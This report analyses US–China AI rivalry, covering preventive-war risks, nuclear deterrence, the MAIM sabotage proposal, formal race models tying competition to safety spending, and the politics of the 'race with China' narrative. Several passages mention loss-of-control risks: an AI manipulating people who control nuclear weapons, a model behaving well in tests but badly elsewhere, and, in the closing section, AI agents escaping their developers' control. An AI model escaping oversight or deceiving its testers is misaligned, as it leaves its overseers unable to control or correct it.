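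Two other contributors to that collection disagree about whether faster AI progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks fast progress is the danger, because the strategic situation could change within weeks and leave no time for the diplomacy that stabilised the Cold War. Kreps is concerned about misjudgement, which openness would reduce, while Brundage is concerned about sudden change. In the ten-period example, A attacks despite perfect information because the shift is sudden, and a faster race would make that problem worse.

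### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the collection, he argues that AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Both would require thousands of steps to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. If an attacker had to destroy 100 submarines and launchers and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs near the enemy's cities.

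If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, the weaker side can keep raising the risk of a nuclear exchange, so which side cares more matters at least as much as which side is stronger.

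*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that an AGI race lacks this protection. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the up-front cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, V is about 12 when π is 90%, but 910 when π is 10%. A state whose weapons are likely to survive is therefore fairly safe, and so is waiting. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, the winner dominates in every domain and the loser has no way to retaliate. Waiting also exposes the loser to disaster if the winner can't control its system.

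The conclusion depends on AGI disarming the loser. If China's nuclear weapons would survive, as Fearon's argument implies, the loser could still retaliate, and much of the contrast with the Cold War disappears. But Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate the people who control the weapons. He also expects even small improvements in first-strike ability to lead to costly and dangerous countermeasures. Leaders might wrongly believe they were about to lose their deterrent, and Mueller stresses that their decisions depend on what they believe.

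### The triple risk of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. It describes the last danger as new and potentially the worst.

A power shift driven by AI could lead to war in several ways. Automated forces would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The two sides might also misjudge their relative strength, so that both expect to win. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missile silos. Even independent testers disagree by several months about how far behind China's public models are, and secret military systems would be much harder to judge. A country might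 also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that preventive war would happen. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and think an attack might not end the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

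Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Trump uses it to mean AI in general. He has also dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports, which suggests that Rendall and colleagues are right about his disbelief.

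The paper makes a good case that AI could make a crisis harder to manage, because this requires only confusion and haste. Its case that AI would cause a preventive war is weaker, since leaders would have to believe in superintelligence, expect an attack to work, and accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The paper estimates no probabilities. It also argues that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke China to start. China's public behaviour supports the first claim, but a government with a secret programme might behave the same way.

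### Threatening to sabotage each other's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the ability to attack AI projects could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state's bid for superintelligence threatened other states, those states would sabotage it, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Because each state would expect this, none would make the bid. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

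In the ten-period example, MAIM would keep A's chances from collapsing. But it has several weaknesses as a deterrent. A project close to superintelligence may look from outside like any other large training run, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government might therefore strike too late, or strike a project that was no threat.

The threat also becomes more dangerous as computer security improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI projects could withstand hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and the situation would be very unstable. They regard deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but expect it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

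Retaliation in kind might not deter the state that is behind in AI. If China destroyed the leading American project and lost its own weaker one in return, it might consider itself better off. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) compares this to a chess player gladly giving up a rook to take a queen. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse, which could lead to a larger war. It might also be unable to prove who had carried out a covert attack.

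Other critics prefer to make attacks less likely to succeed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the fourth row of the table above, if A's present chance of success were cut from 0.7 to 0.3, its gain from attacking would fall from 6 to 2, which is no more than it could get from peace.

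Resilience and MAIM are difficult to combine because MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Spreading computing across many protected sites is also expensive and less efficient. Resilience does not reassure a country that expects to lose the race, and such a country might look for a target outside the United States.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is the most obvious such target. China claims the island, whose factories make most of the best American-designed AI chips. Many people expect the factories to discourage war, because fighting would probably stop production and damage economies everywhere, including China's.

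American export controls have weakened this restraint, because Chinese companies can no longer legally buy most of the best AI chips made in Taiwan. A war would still cut them off from Taiwan's other chips and much of their foreign trade. But it would harm AI development more in the United States than in China, because a blockade of Taiwan would stop most of Nvidia's production, while Huawei's chips come mainly from factories in China. The United States would still have far more chips installed, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, also has factories in Arizona, so a blockade would slow the growth of the American lead without erasing it.

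Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be less useful to China than shutting them down. The factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and thousands of engineers, and would be hard to run if foreign suppliers withdrew. If Beijing did attack because of the chip industry, its motive would more likely be to deny the chips to the United States.

Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race would raise the risk of a crisis over Taiwan becoming a war, but China's claim to the island is much older than AI and could lead to war without it. AI's effect on the fighting is uncertain. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early on, but he guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet would have to cross about 100 miles of sea to reach Taiwan. Mueller says that in a war over Taiwan,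 China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had played no part in causing the war.

At the September 2026 summit, Xi also urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to DNA India. Trump had earlier held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "very good negotiating chip". The commitment problem applies here too. If Beijing expects new weapons to make Taiwan much harder to invade, it has a reason to act before they arrive. But withholding them indefinitely would leave Taiwan easier to attack.

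### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They reached agreements on AI at the last two meetings, following an earlier AI agreement between Joe Biden and Xi.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed about AI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any clear plan for further talks |
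| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a regular AI dialogue | A public definition of an "incident" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI | A written text |

Of the three, only the 2024 statement specifically mentions nuclear weapons. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report that quotes the White House, says both leaders affirmed the need for human control and for caution in developing military AI. The Shenzhen understanding presumably covers nuclear use as a major military action. According to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), the leaders also discussed in Shenzhen how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but that is separate from command over the weapons they already have.

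Most of what is publicly known about the Shenzhen understanding comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

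Requiring a human decision might not slow a crisis much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who took only a few seconds to approve a strike proposed by an AI would satisfy the rule as Bessent described it.

The incident channel could be more useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could show that an AI agent had broken into the other's infrastructure by accident. A quick call might prevent retaliation if the right official answered and the other side believed the explanation. In November, Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

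These measures address misunderstanding but do little about the commitment problem, because they don't limit how quickly either country can gain power. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist on China, thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Brundage thinks inspectors could start with the chips, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips wouldn't show what they were being used for, and governments would have to let inspectors check that without exposing military or commercial secrets.

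## Why might a closer rival lead AI developers to spend less on safety?

If safety work slows development, a developer with a long lead can do more of it without being overtaken than one with a rival close behind. Safety investment here means the money, staff, compute and time used to make AI systems safe instead of more capable. Formal models of technology races make this argument precise and show when it fails. A rival that is behind and desperate can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, and both sides can decide to slow down if they face a shared danger.

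### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

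A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That is also roughly its chance of building an AI that works, so its payoff from overtaking is about s − Δ. Its payoff from letting the leader win is (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes only if

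s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without provoking the laggard, and it chooses exactly that level, which leaves a 1 − Δ/e chance of disaster. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader chooses total safety.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
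| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, compared with only 0.1 if it let the leader win. The leader wins in every row where it has an advantage, so the laggard increases the danger without building anything, because it is close enough to win if the leader takes more care.

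### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three levels of knowledge, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
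| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close together. But this knowledge can also reveal a wide gap, which lets both teams take more care, and for weak teams with low enmity that benefit can outweigh the added danger of a close race.

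In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then does more to raise a team's chance of winning. Races are safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless the race is very decisive (m above about 6 in the paper's plotted example).

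In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case is good evidence that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

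### Desperate laggards and safety research that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a technology race in which states learn as they compete. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that doesn't much mind losing waits until it catches up. The danger comes from a laggard that would hate to lose and whose cruder technology has a decent chance of working, because it deploys that technology before it understands the risks. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so closing the gap would reduce the danger.

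Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a close race because, in their model, precautions slow a team by the same amount no matter how much it knows. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether the knowledge that makes a system more capable also makes it easier to control.

One experiment offers some support for the idea that developers take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. This evidence is fragile, because the results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses, and the effect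 of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. A more robust finding was that participants took risks after their opponent did. The experiment does not show how a government or an AI company would behave.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In the following example, losing is half as bad as a disaster, and the state picks the option with the least expected harm.

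| Option | Disaster | Win | Lose | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, well-understood version | 5% | 40% | 55% | 0.325 |
| Powerful version, before safety research | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.400 |
| Powerful version, after safety research | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0.275 |

The research halves the danger of the powerful version, but the state then switches to it, which raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. A breakthrough that cut the danger below 5% would make everyone safer. A smaller improvement would also help if the rivalry were so intense that the state was already using the powerful version. The finding is therefore a poor argument against safety research in an all-out race.

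### What a shift toward China would change

The advantage Δ in *Racing to the Precipice* measures a developer's lead relative to the delay that full safety precautions would cause. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, the six-month American lead counts as 0.5, and at enmity 0.8 the chance of disaster is 38%. If they would delay it by five years, the same lead counts as 0.1, and the chance is 88%. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they show that little can be inferred about safety from a lag in months alone.

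In this model, the risk depends on the size of the lead, not on which country holds it. If China went from 0.6 behind to 0.6 ahead, the chance of disaster at enmity 0.8 would rise from 25% to 100% as the two drew level, then fall back to 25%. A shrinking American lead is therefore more dangerous than a large, settled Chinese one. But if *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right about desperate laggards, keeping China slightly behind could be worse than letting it catch up.

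A Chinese lead and an American lead of the same size could carry different risks, because the leader's safety level depends on how much the laggard would hate to lose, or its "enmity". Suppose enmity is 0.6 in China and 0.9 in the United States. An American lead of 0.3 then gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a Chinese lead of 0.3 gives 67%, because the Americans would take bigger risks to overtake. The two governments might also fear accidents to different degrees. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disaster, and find that a democracy would still cut its precautions when racing an autocracy. They present the assumption as plausible but don't test it on AI.

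A race narrative could reduce safety without any change in China's position, because a developer's safety level depends on how large it believes its lead is. If an American developer is ahead by 0.6 but thinks its lead is only 0.2, it lowers its safety level from 0.75 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 75%. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but makes the leader lose the race. A developer that is ahead by 0.2 but thinks it is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and a well-informed rival overtakes it with a level just under 0.55. The chance of disaster is then about 45%, compared with 75% if the leader had known its true lead. A government that cares mainly about winning therefore has a reason to overestimate its rival, even though this makes an accident more likely.

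### Do the assumptions hold?

The models assume that whoever finishes first gets most of the benefit. If the loser could soon copy the winner, losing would matter less and enmity would be lower. At an advantage of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Forethought's argument about copying by rivals supports the same conclusion. The effect on enmity, though, depends on whether leaders believe the advantage would be short-lived.

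Treating each country as a single player is harder to defend. American companies compete with one another, and the closest rival to the leading American developer is usually another American company. If enmity were the same among all developers, a Chinese company's progress wouldn't matter in *Racing to the Precipice* until it reached second place. If enmity varies, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e for every rival, where Δ is its lead over that rival and e is the enmity. An American rival 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese rival 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9 would allow only 0.33, so the Chinese rival would set the limit despite being further behind. But if the American rival's enmity rose to 0.4, the limit would fall to 0.25, and slowing China down would make no difference.

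*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies with no foreign rival. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only part of the way to the rule's pace. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, not data, but the model shows that domestic competition could be enough to make companies sacrifice safety. In the main version of the model, more competitors also make each company race harder, so a Chinese company that joined the leading group would add to the pressure.

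The results also depend on the assumption that an accident harms everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only a developer that skips precautions risks suffering a disaster. This gives a laggard a reason to wait, since the leader might ruin itself. If the laggard in the two-team example could then finish alone and in complete safety, its payoff from waiting would rise from (1 − e)s to 1 − es, and it would overtake only if s were above (1 + Δ)/(1 + e). With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.67 without being overtaken. An AI that escaped human control could harm both countries, while a faulty system in a Chinese power grid would mainly harm China. The danger from racing is therefore greatest for accidents that cross borders.

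### Can safety make a developer faster?

In all of these models, a safer developer is slower. This is plausible because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. But some safety work also improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions by using human feedback, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred its answers to those of an earlier model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Safety work that makes AI agents follow orders more reliably would also make them more useful to companies and armies.

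In the two-team model, if each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by only k units, the team's score is c − ks and the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(ke). With an advantage (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level from 0.25 to 0.5, and cutting k to 0.25 allows total safety. If k were negative, safety would speed a team up, and a closer rival would lead to more safety.

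Competition can also increase safety investment when customers choose the safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on a shared AI provider and finds that competing on safety generally makes them invest more than they would if they coordinated to maximise profit. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves less money to invest.

This argument works best for failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes files. A buyer has much less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. A model might also behave well in ordinary use and badly in situations nobody tested, so work that makes it more useful could give a false impression of safety. Races probably most threaten work on these less visible risks.

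### When a shared danger leads to restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. They distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when each situation arises. Each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses", which means putting safety ahead of speed. A state that pauses can still win. The results below use their formulas for a race in which the loser gets nothing, luck plays a small part, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

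| Frontrunner's lead | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
| None | Both pause, if they trust each other | 0% |
| None | Both race, if they don't | 15% |

Here, China's catching up could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on trust. If a catastrophe were only 1.5 times as bad as victory is good, both states would race when evenly matched, and catching up would only add danger. Roussel and colleagues point to polls and expert warnings as signs that people are coming to see a catastrophe as worse. This evidence is indirect, because governments may judge the harm differently from the people who answer polls.

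*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe wouldn't deter states from racing. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a state faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or goes first, so only the advantage of winning affects its decision. The paper also summarises a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can instead be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. The results differ because the RAND model allows one side's restraint to influence the other's choice, while the preemption model starts with a race already under way.

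*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that can each watch the other and change speed at any time. Both race when the risk of catastrophe is low, but when it is high, endless racing is no longer stable, and a leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain if developers can hide their newest systems, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

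Sharing knowledge might also keep a laggard from racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. If China nearly caught up with the United States, such a pact could therefore become harder to reach, even though both sides would have more to fear from a race.

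## Has rivalry with China reduced safety work in practice?

American officials have repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason to drop, delay or block rules on AI safety. There is much less evidence that China's progress has led companies to do less safety work. Competition among American companies has probably done more to reduce it.

### Who promotes the race narrative?

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of a campaign dating back to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. The article draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim into how American technology companies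 have used China in their lobbying, including advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

The companies wanted different things. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a Facebook privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI both won large contracts. The increase and the contracts don't prove that the lobbying worked, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

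Fear of China can support opposite policies. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz puts beating China ahead of regulating AI, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to stop his industry's suppliers from selling their chips to China. Joe Biden's senior officials were also preoccupied with China, according to reporting cited by Transformer. Yet Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. Both administrations saw China as a rival but disagreed about regulation, so fear of China can't by itself explain the change.

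Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race with China to build AGI began as a fiction, and that the real race is among American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China he argues that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. But in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote him calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

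In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks put more weight on governments than on companies. They found that the narrative comes largely from officials' view of AI as a matter of national security, although critics also say it serves technology firms and exaggerates China's abilities.

Other writers reply that the rivalry is real. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that DeepSeek also talks about AGI, though Chinese policymakers have other priorities. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that Chinese executives say a shortage of chips is holding them back. He argues that America's lead in compute will last only if policy preserves it.

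In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the competition and its risks are real, but that the story of one decisive race to AGI is incomplete. This view fits the public evidence best. Chinese companies compete hard for customers and have stayed about half a year behind the leading American models, but they could do this even if their government didn't believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything.

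Both sides also accuse each other of manipulating the debate. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations targeting the American debate about AI. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if their opponents look like dupes of Beijing, but its findings may still be true. Neither report shows that the campaigns changed many minds.

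### Is this another missile gap?

Critics of the narrative can point to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that Americans imagined in the late 1950s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it didn't exist, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had contractors, plans and political support that no longer depended on the original mistake.

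Many Americans have a similarly mistaken view of Chinese AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% named the United States (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Industry has encouraged such beliefs. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That doesn't match private investment, where the United States is far ahead, though Wang may have been counting something else.

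The comparison has limits, because Soviet missiles were secret, whereas anyone can download and test most leading Chinese models. American leaders also no longer need to claim that the country is behind. In September 2026 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and added that "we're leading by a lot", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the race models, a large lead gives a developer room for more precautions, but Trump treats precautions as a risk to the lead. If narrow and wide leads both count as reasons not to regulate, China's actual position has little effect on the conclusion.

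### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

One randomised experiment comes close to testing this. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey in which some respondents first read a short news article, and all then answered questions about military AI and cooperation with China. An article in which a security official urged America to stay ahead made little difference. An article in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for more military investment by 27%.

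The experiment can't measure the effect of the race narrative, because everyone, including the people who saw no article, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It also included no questions about safety rules.

America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question about limits on AI before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The poll had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking twice with an obvious hint in between.

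Two other polls suggest an effect of similar size. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), about 20% chose rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China" over caution. The polls differ in sample and wording, so the 11-point difference is only a rough indication. On this evidence, mentioning China persuades perhaps one person in eight, which is far too few to produce a majority for speed.

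*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, among seven countries, support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. Politicians who cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules are therefore not following public opinion. If the idea of a race with China has weakened regulation, it has probably done so by persuading officials, or by giving them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted.

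### Rules that officials opposed in China's name

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The plan appeared in July under the title "Winning the Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, summarises the plan as claiming that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

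The plan criticized regulation, but it also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government tests of the most powerful models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which dropped "safety" from the name and gained the job of assessing foreign models. Rivalry with China thus gave a government testing office a new purpose, and its work on hacking is useful for safety regardless of who built the model.

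Officials have had mixed success when they used China to argue against specific measures.

| Measure | The argument | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws for ten years, 2025 | State laws would make America lose the race to China | The House passed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | America is in a race with its adversaries | The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court |
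| Executive order on voluntary government access to unreleased models, May 2026 | The order could get in the way of America's lead over China | Trump postponed the signing, but the government issued an order by early June |

The last case has the clearest statement of motive. Hours before the signing ceremony, Trump said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to endanger that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). There are other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several chief executives couldn't attend. PYMNTS relays reports that technology leaders had objected to parts of the text, and a former White House adviser reportedly warned that a voluntary review might not stay voluntary. China may have been the real reason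 or just the easiest one to give in public. The postponement lasted only a few weeks.

The argument also did not stop some states from passing AI safety laws. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law in December.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but thinks abandoning rules would not help one of them win, because rivals catch up within months. He cites a performance gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This figure has the same weakness as other percentage gaps in AI scores, but a six-month lag supports the same point.

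A rule's effect on the race depends on whether it delays each release by a fixed time or slows research itself. If a rule required two weeks of extra testing before each release, it would take about 8% off a six-month lead. Every later model would also arrive two weeks late, but the delays would not add up. A rule that slowed research by 8% would be more serious, because the delay would grow every year. Most of the disputed measures would require testing, disclosure or incident reports, so their direct effect on the race would be small. Supporters of deregulation have a better case against 50 conflicting state laws, which could take up much more of a company's time.

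### Restraint in 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that fear of China does not dominate American policy. After AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown or for giving safety measures time to catch up. On 28 September OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed internal safety tests.

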